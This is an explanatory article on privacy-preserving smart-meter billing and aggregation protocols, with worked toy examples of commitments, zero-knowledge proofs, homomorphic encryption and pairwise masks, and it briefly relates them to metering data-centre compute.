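# Privacy-preserving smart meter protocols and what they suggest for metering AI compute

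## What smart meters record and what a private protocol must prove

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses in each short period of the day and sends the figures to the utility. Older meters show only a running total. According to *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, by Danezis, Rial and colleagues, older meters were read manually once every month to every quarter, while smart meters are read remotely every 15 to 30 minutes. Each interval reading gives the energy used in one of these periods. Half-hourly recording produces 48 readings a day, or about 1,440 a month, instead of a single number. Plotted in order, they form the household's load curve.

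Governments pushed for smart meters. According to *SoK*, a 2012 survey by Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, the United States passed a law promoting smart grids in December 2007. A 2009 European directive called for meters in 80% of homes by 2020 wherever early trials went well. From about 2010, cryptographers responded with protocols that let the utility learn a bill or a neighbourhood total without seeing anyone's load curve. A protocol here is a fixed sequence of messages between meter, household and utility.

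Compute metering measures the computation a data centre performs so that an outside party, such as a regulator, can check a claim about it. The parties are in much the same position as those in smart metering, because the outside party wants a trustworthy total and the operator wants to hide the detail.

### What 48 readings a day reveal

A monthly total doesn't show when electricity was used. If two homes each use 300 kWh in June, an old meter records the same usage for both, even if one is empty from eight to six every weekday and the other belongs to a night-shift nurse who sleeps through the morning. Half-hourly readings from a smart meter show the difference within days.

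Consumption totals can do harm even without finer readings. Jawurek and colleagues describe how police in 1970s Germany found the hideout of Rolf Heissler, a member of the Red Army Faction, by looking for homes with low consumption and cash payments. More recently, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), Sacramento's municipal utility gave police more than 33,000 tips about homes whose high consumption might indicate cannabis growing. The threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and was later lowered. The campaign group EFF, which represents the petitioners, reports that the court found a breach of a state privacy statute. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* followed in January 2026. The case is good evidence that police will use consumption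 data if they can get it, but it doesn't show what finer readings add, because the tips were based on monthly totals.

The best-known experiment used much finer data than a utility normally collects. In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010) recorded the total power draw of three homes every second for two months. Software grouped stretches of similar consumption, and the researchers filtered out machines that run by themselves, such as refrigerators, by checking what still ran when nobody seemed to be active. They labelled the remaining events using diaries that the residents kept for at least three days. In one breakfast, the method identified the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens. When the researchers replotted the same breakfast with one reading every 30 seconds, they could no longer tell the appliances apart. They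 judged that hourly or minute-by-minute data would still show whether someone stayed at home during sick leave or slept through the night, but they did not measure how often such inferences would be correct, and they studied only three homes.

Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, went further, using a sealed commercial meter that took a reading every two seconds in one German house. Some televisions draw more power during bright scenes, so the researchers predicted a film's power curve from the brightness of its frames. With no large appliance running, the correlation between predicted and measured power was 0.94, 0.98 and 0.93 over the first five minutes of three films. One of the other televisions they tried gave no usable match. A half-hourly reading combines 900 of those two-second readings into one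 number, so it is unlikely to reveal which film was playing.

How well half-hourly data reveals which appliances a household has varies by appliance and by dataset. In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested 11 classification methods on five collections of household data, all at 30-minute intervals, to detect whether each of 13 appliances was present. They scored the methods by macro F1, which is 1 for perfect detection and around 0.5 or a little less for random guessing. In one collection the best method reached 0.84 for water heaters but only 0.54 for dishwashers; in another its score for dishwashers was about 0.84. Kettles averaged about 0.45, no better than guessing, because a kettle boils for only a few minutes and is hard to distinguish in a half-hourly total. Two of the paper's four authors work at the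 French supplier EDF, and the paper treats detection as a way to offer customers personalised services, though the same computation is the intrusion that privacy advocates fear.

Lengthening the interval between readings protects privacy only partly. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, using a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 of the 1,589 households in an Upper Austrian field trial. They trained classifiers to guess eight household traits from a single week of an unfamiliar home's data, then repeated the test with the readings summed over longer intervals. They scored the classifiers on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect classification. The score for whether more than two people lived in the home was 0.57 at 15 minutes and 0.54 at one hour, and weak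 at coarser intervals. The score for dwelling size fell from about 0.65 to roughly 0.36 at the coarse end, where the classifier sees as little as one number per week.

Recording electricity use every hour instead of every 15 minutes adds almost no protection against guesses about a household's traits, and even a weekly total reveals something about the size of a home. The traits came from questionnaires, and the researchers assumed that they held all year, so some labels were probably wrong. A protocol that reveals only the bill can prevent every leak except what the bill itself reveals.

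Deleting the customer's name from meter readings protects privacy less than it might seem. Jawurek and colleagues describe earlier work in which Jawurek and others trained a classifier on 221 days of real, pseudonymized readings from 53 households, and it could tell the households' consumption traces apart. A household's load curve is distinctive, and anyone who can match a few events in it to a known home can re-identify the customer.

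### Which readings each use needs

Utilities have legitimate uses for the data. For most of these uses, the final result is a sum of readings, either over time for one household or across many households for one period.

| Use | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|
| Billing | A weighted sum over time for one household: each interval reading times the price in that period |
| Settlement | A sum over all of one supplier's households, for each settlement period |
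| Network management | Mostly a sum over the households on one stretch of cable; single households for locating faults |
| Theft detection | A sum over the households behind a shared meter; single households for tracing the thief |
| Forecasting | A sum over households, period by period |

Billing is the only one of the five that normally has to produce a result linked to a named customer. If a home uses 0.3 kWh at 20 cents per kWh and then 0.5 kWh at 40 cents, the utility needs to know that the household owes 26 cents. It needs the two readings only to check that total.

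Settlement calculates how much electricity each supplier's customers used in each period and charges the supplier for it. Suppliers buy power in advance and pay for any gap between what they contracted and what their customers used, so accurate settlement requires usage data for each settlement period. It needs only the total for each supplier, but the households in that total change whenever someone switches supplier.

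To detect theft, Danezis and colleagues propose comparing the sum of a group of house meters with the reading from a meter on the cable that feeds them. If the feeder meter shows much more, somebody is probably bypassing a house meter. The comparison doesn't identify which house, so finding it may take individual data. Asghar, Dán and colleagues note in *Smart Meter Data Privacy* that network operators can likewise use totals for a feeder or part of one to control voltage and estimate the state of the network, but may need readings from individual meters to find a fault and plan repairs.

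The uses also differ in how much error and delay are acceptable. A bill must be exact but can wait until the end of the month. A forecast is an estimate, so a little noise in its inputs may not matter. Locating a fault requires data immediately.

### What has to be proved, and with which tools

A household that computes its own bill has a reason to understate it, and a utility that collects every reading may look at more than it needs. A private protocol therefore has to prove that the readings came unaltered from a genuine meter, that the arithmetic on them was right, and that no readings were left out, a property known as completeness. It must also reveal nothing except the agreed result.

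The protocols start from readings the meter has already taken, so they cannot detect a wire that bypasses it. They therefore assume a tamper-evident meter, built so that physical interference leaves detectable traces.

The examples below illustrate the tools with two readings from one home, 3 and 5, in tenths of a kWh. They use numbers so small that the cryptography could be broken by hand; real systems use numbers dozens or hundreds of digits long. Most of the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

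A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, the meter signs the reading 5 by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after division by 33, which is 14. Anyone can cube 14 and divide by 33, and the remainder is 5 again. If someone changes the reading to 4 in transit, the check fails. The meter that Greveler and colleagues tested sent its readings and its identity unsigned and unencrypted, so an attacker could have sent false readings in its name. A signature prevents this forgery but does not hide the reading.

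**Commitment.** A commitment fixes a hidden number so that its owner cannot later change it, without revealing it. The form that matters here is C = g^x h^r, where x is the reading, r is a random number that the utility does not know, and g and h are public. Take g = 2 and h = 3, and keep remainders after division by 23. With r = 4 for the first reading and r = 2 for the second:

- C₁ = 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, remainder 4
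- C₂ = 2⁵ × 3² = 288, remainder 12

The utility sees 4 and 12. It learns nothing about the reading from the 4, because a reading of 0 with r = 3 would also have given 4. A household could cheat by presenting that second pair instead of the true one, and with numbers this small anyone can find such a pair by trial and error. With full-size numbers, there is no known practical way for a household to find one unless it knows which power of g equals h.

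Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings, because multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents. Here 4 × 12 = 48, which leaves remainder 2. The commitment to the total reading, 8, with the random numbers summed to 6, is 2⁸ × 3⁶, which also leaves remainder 2. Raising a commitment to a power multiplies the reading inside it by the exponent, so a utility can apply prices this way when it checks a bill. If the meter signs the commitments, the utility can be sure that they came from the meter without learning the readings.

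A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose the household wants to show that it can open the combined commitment, 2, to a total of 8 while keeping the 6 secret. Removing the factor 2⁸ from the commitment leaves 16, so the household must show that it knows which power of 3 leaves remainder 16.

1. The household picks a random number, 5, and sends 3⁵, remainder 13.
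2. The utility replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The household sends 5 + 4 × 6 = 29, which it can shorten to 7 because the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps.
4. The utility checks that 3⁷ and 13 × 16⁴ leave the same remainder. Both leave 2.

The random 5 hides the 6 inside the answer. A household that did not know the 6 could prepare a false first message only by guessing the challenge in advance, and here the guess has a one-in-eleven chance of being right. Molina-Markham and colleagues explain that the chance of cheating successfully shrinks exponentially with the number of challenges. For a plain sum, the household could just reveal the 6. Proofs become necessary when the bill depends on the readings in a more complicated way, for instance when the price per kWh rises with consumption.

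**Additively homomorphic encryption** scrambles numbers so that only a key holder can read them, but lets someone without the key combine them into an encryption of their sum. In a toy version of Paillier, a standard scheme, 3 can encrypt to 53 and 5 to 49. Multiplying 53 by 49 and dividing by 225 leaves a remainder of 122, which the key holder decrypts to 8. The key holder could also decrypt 53 separately, so a protocol must prevent anyone from decrypting a single household's reading.

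**Mask.** A mask is a secret number added to a reading to hide it, chosen so that all the masks in a group cancel in the total. Danezis and colleagues build them from secrets that pairs of houses share. Let houses A, B and C have readings 3, 5 and 2, and let A and B share the secret 40, A and C 17, and B and C 25. In each pair one house adds the secret and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60
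- B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10
- C sends 2 − 17 − 25 = −40

The aggregator, the party that collects and totals the protected readings, adds the three and gets 10, which is correct. If C's message doesn't arrive, the other two add up to 50 instead of 8.

Masks and encryption protect the readings that go into a sum, but the sum can still expose someone. For example, subtracting the total for a street without one house from the total for the whole street gives that house's reading. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change the probability of any published result.

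## Billing from committed readings with zero-knowledge proofs

A customer's own computer can calculate an electricity bill, and the utility can check the bill without seeing any interval readings. Danezis and colleagues published a complete design for this in 2010. Its three participants are a tamper-evident meter, a device the customer trusts (such as a computer, phone or web browser) and the utility. The meter sends its readings only to the customer's device, so the utility learns about consumption only through that device.

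### The 2010 protocol, step by step

1. The utility signs its tariff and sends it to the customer.
2. At the end of each interval the meter makes a commitment to the reading and another to whatever else affects the price, normally the time. It adds one to a counter and signs the counter and the two commitments together.
3. The meter passes the customer's device the reading, the signed commitments and the random number inside each commitment. Cryptographers call this random number the opening, because whoever has it can show which reading the commitment contains.
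4. At the end of the billing period the device prices every reading and adds up the bill. Where the price depends on the reading itself, the device also prepares a zero-knowledge proof that each price follows from the signed tariff.
5. The device sends the utility the bill, one combined opening, the signed commitments and any proofs, all under the customer's signature.
6. The utility checks the signatures, the counter and the proofs. It then combines the commitments into a single commitment to the bill and tests whether the reported bill and opening fit it.

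Because the customer has signed the message, the utility can't later claim that the customer reported a different amount. The utility can ask to see a particular reading, for instance if it suspects abuse, and a customer who agrees opens only the commitment to that reading.

The meter holds no tariff and runs no billing software. Everyone already has to trust the sealed meter's readings, so it could also compute the bill and report only the total, but Danezis and colleagues argue that this would make it larger, more expensive and harder for measurement authorities to certify. Changing the structure of the tariff would mean upgrading every meter, remotely or in person. The bill would also be only as correct as the meter's software, which outsiders cannot check. With committed readings, the utility only has to issue a new signed file to change the tariff. It can sign each new tariff with a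 new key and accept only proofs that match that key, so that customers cannot bill themselves at last year's lower prices.

The customer's device doesn't need to be sealed against tampering, because if it is faulty or has been altered to cheat, its bill fails the check. But the device holds every reading unencrypted, so the customer's privacy depends on its software. In the researchers' demonstration, a billing website delivered the program that decrypted the readings in the customer's browser. A customer who uses the utility's page this way is trusting that the utility's code doesn't send the readings back. The protocol also works with other vendors' software, if someone writes it.

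### A time-of-use bill

Under a public time-of-use tariff, the price depends only on when the electricity is used. The utility knows which half hour each commitment covers, and therefore the price, so the device does not need to hide which line of the tariff it used. A fast version of the protocol handles this case without zero-knowledge proofs.

Take three intervals:

| Interval | Reading | Price per unit | Cost | Opening | Opening × price |
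|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | | | 90 | | 210 |

The device sends the utility 90 and 210. The utility has the three signed commitments. It raises each one to the price for its interval, multiplies the results and checks that

C₁^10 × C₂^20 × C₃^10 = g^90 × h^210

The two sides are equal because C₁ is g^3 × h^5, so its 10th power is g^30 × h^50. The other two commitments give g^20 × h^140 and g^40 × h^20. Multiplying the three results adds their exponents, which gives g^90 × h^210.

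With the small numbers used earlier (g = 2, h = 3, remainders after division by 23), the three commitments are 12, 4 and 6. Their powers leave remainders of 2, 13 and 4, and the product of these, 104, leaves 12. The other side of the check, 2^90 × 3^210, also leaves 12. If the device claims a bill of 80 instead, that side leaves 1 and the utility rejects the bill. The utility can include a standing charge by multiplying in g raised to the fixed amount.

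The utility can't work back from 90 to the readings. Readings of 9, 0 and 0 would have cost the same, and so would 1, 4 and 0. Each of these sets has openings that fit everything the utility has seen.

That protection has a limit, because the total can reveal the readings. Suppose the utility set prices of 1, 100 and 10,000 for the three intervals. The bill would be 40,103, and anyone could read off 3, 1 and 4. A customer would notice such a tariff, but repeated billing is less conspicuous. If the utility cuts the second price from 20 to 10 and asks for a new bill on the same readings, the total falls from 90 to 80, so the second reading must have been 1. An advantage of the design is that any number of calculations can run on the same certified readings, but each exact answer gives the utility another equation, and with enough equations it can solve for the readings. The customer's software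 would have to keep track of what it had already answered. *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited* (Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2016), which revises the protocol, mentions a scheme that hides even the total by padding the bill and returning the excess through rebates.

### Tariffs with thresholds

Some tariffs charge more per unit as consumption rises. In the example that Danezis and colleagues use, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each and each unit above 7 costs 8. Using 9 units therefore costs 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 42.

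The fast version fails here. To raise the commitment to the right price, the utility would have to know which price applied, and that would tell it whether the household had used more than 7 units. So the device has to prove that it used the right line of the tariff without revealing which line that was. The utility prepares for this by turning the tariff into a table and signing each row separately:

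| From | To | Cost of everything below this band | Price per unit in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | maximum | 26 | 8 |

For a consumption of 9 the device takes the last row and computes 26 + (9 − 7) × 8 = 42. It commits to the 42 and proves three things about the hidden numbers:

- it holds the utility's signature on the row it used;
- the consumption in the meter's commitment lies within the limits of that row;
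- the price in the new commitment follows from the row and the consumption.

Without the signature, a customer could invent a row with a price of zero. The range proof stops a customer from using a genuine row that doesn't apply. For 9 units, the first row would give a charge of 18 and the second row a charge of 36.

The protocol uses a type of signature devised by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya. The customer can disguise it so that the utility can check that it is genuine without learning which row it belongs to. An ordinary signature would reveal the row, because the utility would recognise the one it had issued.

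The range proof uses the fact that if m is a whole number and is zero or more, 4m + 1 is the sum of three squares. To show that 9 is at least 7, the device takes m = 9 − 7 = 2. Then 4m + 1 is 9, which is 1² + 2² + 2², and the device proves in zero knowledge that it knows three such numbers. A customer who tried to bill 9 units under the first row would have to prove that 9 is at most 3. Then m would be 3 − 9 = −6 and 4m + 1 would be −23, which cannot be a sum of squares because it is negative.

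Making one of these proofs for every half hour takes the device a lot of computation. But thresholds can also apply to the total for a day or a month. Because commitments can be added together, the device can combine the month's commitments and make a single proof about the total.

A utility could also set the price with a curve instead of steps. In the 2010 protocol, the utility would sign every coefficient of the curve's polynomial, and the proof would grow with the number of coefficients. Rial and colleagues let the utility commit to the whole polynomial at once, which keeps the proof the same size however complicated the curve is. This change doesn't help with stepped or time-of-use tariffs.

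### Making sure that no reading is missing

A customer who calculates the bill correctly could still save money by leaving out the expensive evening readings. The counter lets the utility detect such omissions. For example, if a month's commitments should be numbered 1 to 1,440, the utility can see when number 1,100 is missing.

Dropping the last 20 readings leaves no gap in the counter, so the counter is enough only if the utility knows how many readings to expect. For electricity, the utility knows this because the meter reports at fixed intervals. The same protocol could also bill drivers for the roads they use, where the number of readings varies. For such cases, Danezis and colleagues suggest that the meter sign the number of readings at the end of the billing period and that the customer pass this signed count to the utility.

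The 2016 revision builds the signed count into the protocol, and describes the step as necessary and its absence from the earlier security model as an omission. It also covers customers with more than one meter. In one example, each flat in a building has a water meter, and a second meter measures the water that the flat's washing machine uses in the shared laundry room. If each meter produces its own bill, the utility learns how much the household spends on washing clothes. The revised protocol puts all the meters into one proof and reveals a single total.

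This gives the customer a new way to cheat, by leaving out a whole meter. To prevent that, the utility signs a list of each customer's meters for each period, and the proof has to cover every meter on the list. The utility still sees how many readings each meter produced. Rial and colleagues acknowledge that this number can be sensitive, but say that hiding it would make the protocol less efficient.

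### When the utility also supplies the meter

The commitments hide the readings only as long as the utility doesn't know the openings. A meter gets its openings from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a secret number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The utility will often provide the meters, and if it chooses the seed before installation, it can compute every opening afterwards.

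The third commitment in the bill above has a value of 6 and an opening of 2. A utility that knows the opening can divide out 3², which leaves 16. This is 2⁴, so the reading was 4. The attack also works with full-size numbers, because a half-hourly reading has few possible values and the utility can try them all. The customer wouldn't notice, because every signature and sum would still be valid.

The 2010 security proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that only one party is dishonest at a time. Danezis and colleagues name the problem themselves and offer a remedy:

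1. The meter signs the plain reading and the counter, and makes no commitment.
2. The customer's device makes the commitment, with an opening of its own choosing.
3. The device proves in zero knowledge that it holds a meter signature on the committed reading. It shows the utility the counter but neither the reading nor the signature.

The remedy requires an additional proof for every reading. The fast version depends on the utility receiving commitments that the meter has signed, so a household that wants this protection cannot use the fast version, even under a simple time-of-use tariff.

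Although a signature isn't secret, hiding it prevents a manipulated meter from using it to leak readings to the utility. Many signature methods allow a large number of valid signatures on the same message, so the meter could keep generating signatures until the last few digits of one encoded the reading. If signatures weren't hidden, the customer's device would then deliver that one to the utility. Rial and colleagues therefore made hidden signatures the normal mode in 2016. A manipulated meter could also send a signal by varying the number of readings, so they suggest fixing that number for each period.

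All of this assumes that the meter cannot send data directly to the utility. If it can, no protocol can stop a dishonest meter from doing so, as the 2016 paper concedes. The 2010 design therefore lets the utility send commands and updates to the measuring part of the meter, but routes everything that part sends out through the customer's device. In smart metering projects at the time, meters reported straight to the utility, so the strongest version of the protocol would have needed a different communications layout as well as new software.

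### Fitting the protocol to existing meters

Two variants were designed to change less of the existing system. In *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum moved the customer's part of the protocol into a component between the meter and the utility, such as a router, a Wi-Fi access point or a program on a home computer. Once a day the meter sends out its readings, openings and signed commitments as if to the utility. The component intercepts them, fetches the tariff, and computes the bill and the combined opening. It forwards these to the utility with the signed commitments, but withholds the readings and individual openings. The utility then performs the same check as in the time-of-use example. Instead of using a counter, the meter signs the number of the day's first interval along with the commitments, so the component can't submit a cheap day's bill in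 place of an expensive day's.

The plug-in design suits gradual adoption because a household without a box sends its full readings as before, and the utility's software detects which kind of message it has received. The meter needs new software for the commitments but no new hardware.

The link between the meter and the utility causes more trouble. A box is easy to put on a cable, but a meter that reports over the mobile network needs reconfiguring, and the box needs its own connection. If the meter encrypts its messages for the utility, the box can't read them unless someone changes the keys. The meter also still chooses the openings, so the attack through the seed works here too.

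Jawurek and colleagues estimate the daily traffic for 96 quarter-hourly readings at 27,284 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for the readings alone. More than half of that total, 14,592 bytes, travels only from the meter to the box. The box sends 12,308 bytes to the utility, about 32 times the size of the readings alone.

The other variant almost eliminates the extra traffic from the meter. The 2010 report outlines it, and Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering*, a guide for meter manufacturers, gives the details. The meter and the customer's device share a secret key, from which both can derive the same openings. The meter computes the commitments, signs a whole batch with one signature and discards them. It transmits only the encrypted readings, their times and the signature. The customer's device decrypts the readings, derives the openings, rebuilds the commitments and sends them to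 the utility with the bill. The utility already has the signature for the batch and checks it against the rebuilt commitments. If the device changes a reading, it produces a different commitment and the signature check fails.

A day of half-hourly readings and times takes 384 bytes, and the signature adds 256. A month takes 11,904 bytes, so a single 256-byte signature for the whole month adds 2.2%. The commitments still have to reach the utility, but they travel over the customer's broadband connection. At 256 bytes each, a month of commitments takes about 380 kilobytes.

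The customer gets a weaker guarantee in exchange for the savings. The utility may store all the encrypted readings, and the key to them stays in the meter. Microsoft presents this as a fallback for customers who refuse to compute their bills, presumably because the utility could then retrieve the key from the meter. The guide says only that utilities have no access to detailed consumption "on a casual basis". It also allows the meter to generate the key and the manufacturer to print it on a label, but the customer then has to trust that nobody kept a copy.

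### How fast the protocols run

The published timings come from very different machines:

| Work and year | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danezis and colleagues, 2010 | One core of an Intel Xeon E5440 server, 2.83 GHz | Fast version, 1,000 readings | 4 ms to prepare, 35 ms to verify |
| Danezis and colleagues, 2010 | The same server | Threshold tariff applied to each of 1,000 readings | 41 s to prove, 89 s to verify |
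| Danezis and colleagues, 2010 | Intel Core 2 Duo P9600, 2.66 GHz, with the customer's part in a browser | Fast version, 336 readings | 190 ms to prepare, 107 ms to verify |
| Jawurek and colleagues, 2011 | Intel Core i5 M540, 2.53 GHz | Plug-in design, 96 readings | 126 ms for the meter's commitments, 9 ms to verify |

The server figures are for 2,048-bit numbers, and those for the plug-in design are for 1,024-bit numbers, which are less secure.

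A utility that uses the fast version can easily verify its customers' bills. Danezis and colleagues calculate that a single core could verify three weeks of bills, or about 1,000 half-hourly readings per household, for all 27 million British households in about 12 days. The threshold tariff is more than two thousand times slower to verify, and 1,000 readings require about 10.6 megabytes of proof, compared with 250 kilobytes for the fast version. These differences are a strong reason to apply thresholds to monthly totals.

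This evidence is weakest on the meter's own workload. Danezis and colleagues did not measure it, but argued that cheap smart cards could easily handle one commitment every 15 or 30 minutes plus an occasional signature. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Smart Meters with Low-Cost Microcontrollers*, Molina-Markham, Danezis and others examined whether cheap hardware could do this work. Jawurek and colleagues timed the meter's part on their test computer and acknowledged that real meters are far slower.

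In *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*, Eccles and Halak (2017) timed single commitments on smaller machines. One commitment took 71 seconds on a Raspberry Pi B+, a hobbyist's computer with a 700 MHz processor, about 26 seconds on a 1.2 GHz Novena board, and 1.1 seconds on a desktop computer with an Intel i5-3570k. The paper also lists barriers to building such protocols into a product.

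The desktop figure is nearly 900 times the 1.3 milliseconds per commitment in the plug-in test, on broadly similar hardware. Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the numbers. The plug-in test used 1,024-bit numbers, 160-bit openings and precomputed tables of powers. Eccles and Halak used a prime of at least 2,048 bits, and their message sizes suggest about 4,096. They also allowed openings as long as the prime, although they note that designers usually keep them much shorter. Quadrupling the length of the numbers makes each multiplication roughly 16 times as slow, and openings 25 times as long require about 25 times as many multiplications, which together give a factor of about 400. The 71 seconds therefore reflect these settings more than the limits of a small processor. Even a 71-second commitment fits comfortably into a half-hour interval, though a meter's processor may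 be weaker than a Raspberry Pi and has other work to do.

The same measurements are a reason to reconsider computing the bill inside the meter. A signature took 2.2 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, so nearly all the computing time goes to the commitments. Eccles and Halak also describe a simpler protocol in which the trusted meter receives the prices, computes the bill and sends one 16-byte message, whereas a bill for 168 readings with commitments takes at least 89,232 bytes. The simpler protocol gives the customer no signed copy of the readings, and so no evidence if the utility overcharges. It also requires sending price updates to the meter, which the 2010 design avoided. Which design is cheaper depends on whether processing power or certified software costs more, and we can't tell that from timings alone. None of the timings so far comes from an installed household meter, and the larger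 field test of private metering, on 100 Dutch meters, didn't include billing.

*A Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Billing Protocol with Dynamic Tariff Policy Adjustment* (Zaredar and Amini, 2025) uses noise instead of cryptographic proofs. A fully trusted meter adds random noise to its readings, with the noise terms summing to zero, and the utility computes the bill from the noisy values. The utility can also recompute bills when the tariff changes. The reported execution time for a full year of billing is about 3.9 seconds.

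Noise that sums to zero preserves the total of the readings, but not necessarily a time-of-use bill. If the noise turns the readings 3, 1 and 4 into 5, 0 and 3, the total is still 8, but the bill at prices of 10, 20 and 10 falls from 90 to 80. The bill stays correct only if the noise sums to zero after each noise term is multiplied by its price.

Zaredar and Amini justify their approach by saying that commitments and proofs require heavy computation. The 2010 figures don't support this for the customer or the utility. At those speeds, the fast version would process a year of half-hourly readings in about 0.7 seconds on one server core. Any saving in computation would have to be on the meter. With their approach, though, the utility loses its independent check on the bill, and the customer's privacy depends on how much noise the meter adds.

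## Adding up household readings with masks and homomorphic encryption

A billing protocol can rely on the customer's own device, because a household may see every reading that goes into its bill. A neighbourhood total has no such device to rely on, because it combines readings that households don't want to show to each other or to the utility. In a private aggregation protocol, each meter therefore masks its reading before sending it, and the masks cancel only when the aggregator adds up the readings from the whole group.

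The examples below use three houses, A, B and C, with readings of 3, 5 and 2. The aggregator should learn only the total, 10. Unless stated otherwise, sums wrap round at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −10 becomes 90. Real meters can wrap round at 2^32, about 4.3 billion, so that every number fits in four bytes.

### Shares under homomorphic encryption

Garcia and Jacobs introduced private aggregation for meters in 2010, in *Privacy-friendly energy-metering via homomorphic encryption*. They wanted to let a substation detect theft by comparing the total from the houses with its own measurement. According to Jawurek and colleagues and to Karopoulos, Ntantogian and Xenakis (2017), in *MASKER*, the protocol works as follows:

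1. Each meter splits its reading into one share per house. The shares are random except that they add up to the reading.
2. The meter keeps one share, encrypts each of the others with the public key of the house it is meant for, and sends them to the substation.
3. The substation can't decrypt the shares, but the encryption is additively homomorphic, so it can combine all the shares meant for one house into a single encrypted sum. It forwards that sum to the house.
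4. Each meter decrypts its sum, adds the share it kept and returns the result.
5. The substation adds up the results.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 51 | 30 | 22 | 3 |
| From B | 64 | 12 | 29 | 5 |
| From C | 8 | 77 | 17 | 2 |
| Column total | 23 | 19 | 68 | 10 |

Each row adds up to one house's reading, and only that house can see the whole row. The substation receives the column totals, 23, 19 and 68. Adding up the table by columns gives the same total as adding it up by rows, so the substation gets the sum of the readings, 10.

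The protocol scales poorly because each of n meters must encrypt n − 1 shares in every interval. That makes 6 encrypted shares for three houses, 9,900 for a hundred and 999,000 for a thousand. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each encrypted share takes 512 bytes, so a hundred houses would send about 5 megabytes every 15 minutes to report readings that fit in 400 bytes. Dividing a thousand houses into ten groups cuts the traffic to about a tenth, but each reading is then hidden in a total for a hundred houses instead of a thousand.

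### Masks from pairwise keys

Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2011), in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, proposed four protocols that use masks instead. The cheapest of them needs heavy traffic only once, when the group forms:

1. Each meter has a private key and receives the public keys of all the others. If A's private key is a and B's is b, their public keys are g^a and g^b. A raises B's public key to the power a, B raises A's to the power b, and both obtain g^(ab). This is the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and an eavesdropper who sees only the public keys has no known practical way to compute the result.
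2. In each interval, A and B both feed their shared key and the interval's number into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. One of them adds this number to its reading and the other subtracts it. A fixed ordering of the meters decides which. Every other pair does the same.
3. Each meter sends its reading plus the sum of its pair numbers, which is its mask.
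4. The aggregator adds up the messages.

With the pair numbers used earlier (40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, 25 for B and C), the interval looks like this:

| House | Reading | Mask | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 + 17 = 57 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40 + 25 = −15, which wraps to 85 | 90 |
| C | 2 | −17 − 25 = −42, which wraps to 58 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A and C send the same message although their readings differ. In the next interval the hash function gives new pair numbers, say 71, 8 and 66. If consumption hasn't changed, the messages are now 82, 0 and 28, which still add up to 10 modulo 100. The masks have to change because if A kept the mask 57, a message of 60 followed by one of 65 would show that its consumption had risen by 5.

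A masked message is as short as an unprotected reading. Kursawe and colleagues tested the protocol with 100 simulated meters. Deriving the shared keys took about 1.4 seconds per meter and was needed only once, and each later mask took less than a millisecond. The manufacturer Elster also put the protocol on its meters, where each reading took under a second.

If C gives its keys to the aggregator, the aggregator can remove the 17 and the 25 from the other messages. The 40 remains, so the aggregator learns that A and B used 8 together but not how much each used. In a larger group, too, it learns only the sum of the readings from the houses that don't collude.

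The protocol's weakness is that nobody can efficiently check a meter's arithmetic from outside. Hash functions lack the algebraic structure that practical zero-knowledge proofs depend on, so the masking software has to run inside the trusted meter. This raises the same objection as computing bills there, because it adds code to a device that measurement authorities have to certify.

### Searching for the total

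Another of the four protocols moves the work to the customer's device and lets the aggregator check it. The meter only has to sign a commitment to its reading, as it does for billing. The masks now sit in the exponents of powers:

1. Everyone derives the same public number g from the interval's number.
2. Each house publishes g raised to its private key.
3. Each house multiplies together the published values of the houses that come after it in the ordering, divides by those of the houses before it, and raises the result to its own private key. This gives g^mask.
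4. It multiplies that by g^reading and sends the product to the aggregator.
5. The aggregator multiplies all the messages. The masks cancel, which leaves g^total.
6. It tries possible totals until one fits.

Take g = 2, keep remainders after division by 23, and let the private keys be 3, 5 and 7. The houses publish 8, 9 and 13. House A multiplies 9 by 13, which leaves 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies this by 2³ = 8 to include its reading of 3. The result is 64, which leaves 18, so A sends 18. Following the same protocol, B sends 8 and C sends 2. The aggregator multiplies the three messages to get 288, which leaves 12. It then tries powers of 2 until it finds that 2^10 also leaves 12, so the total reading is 10.

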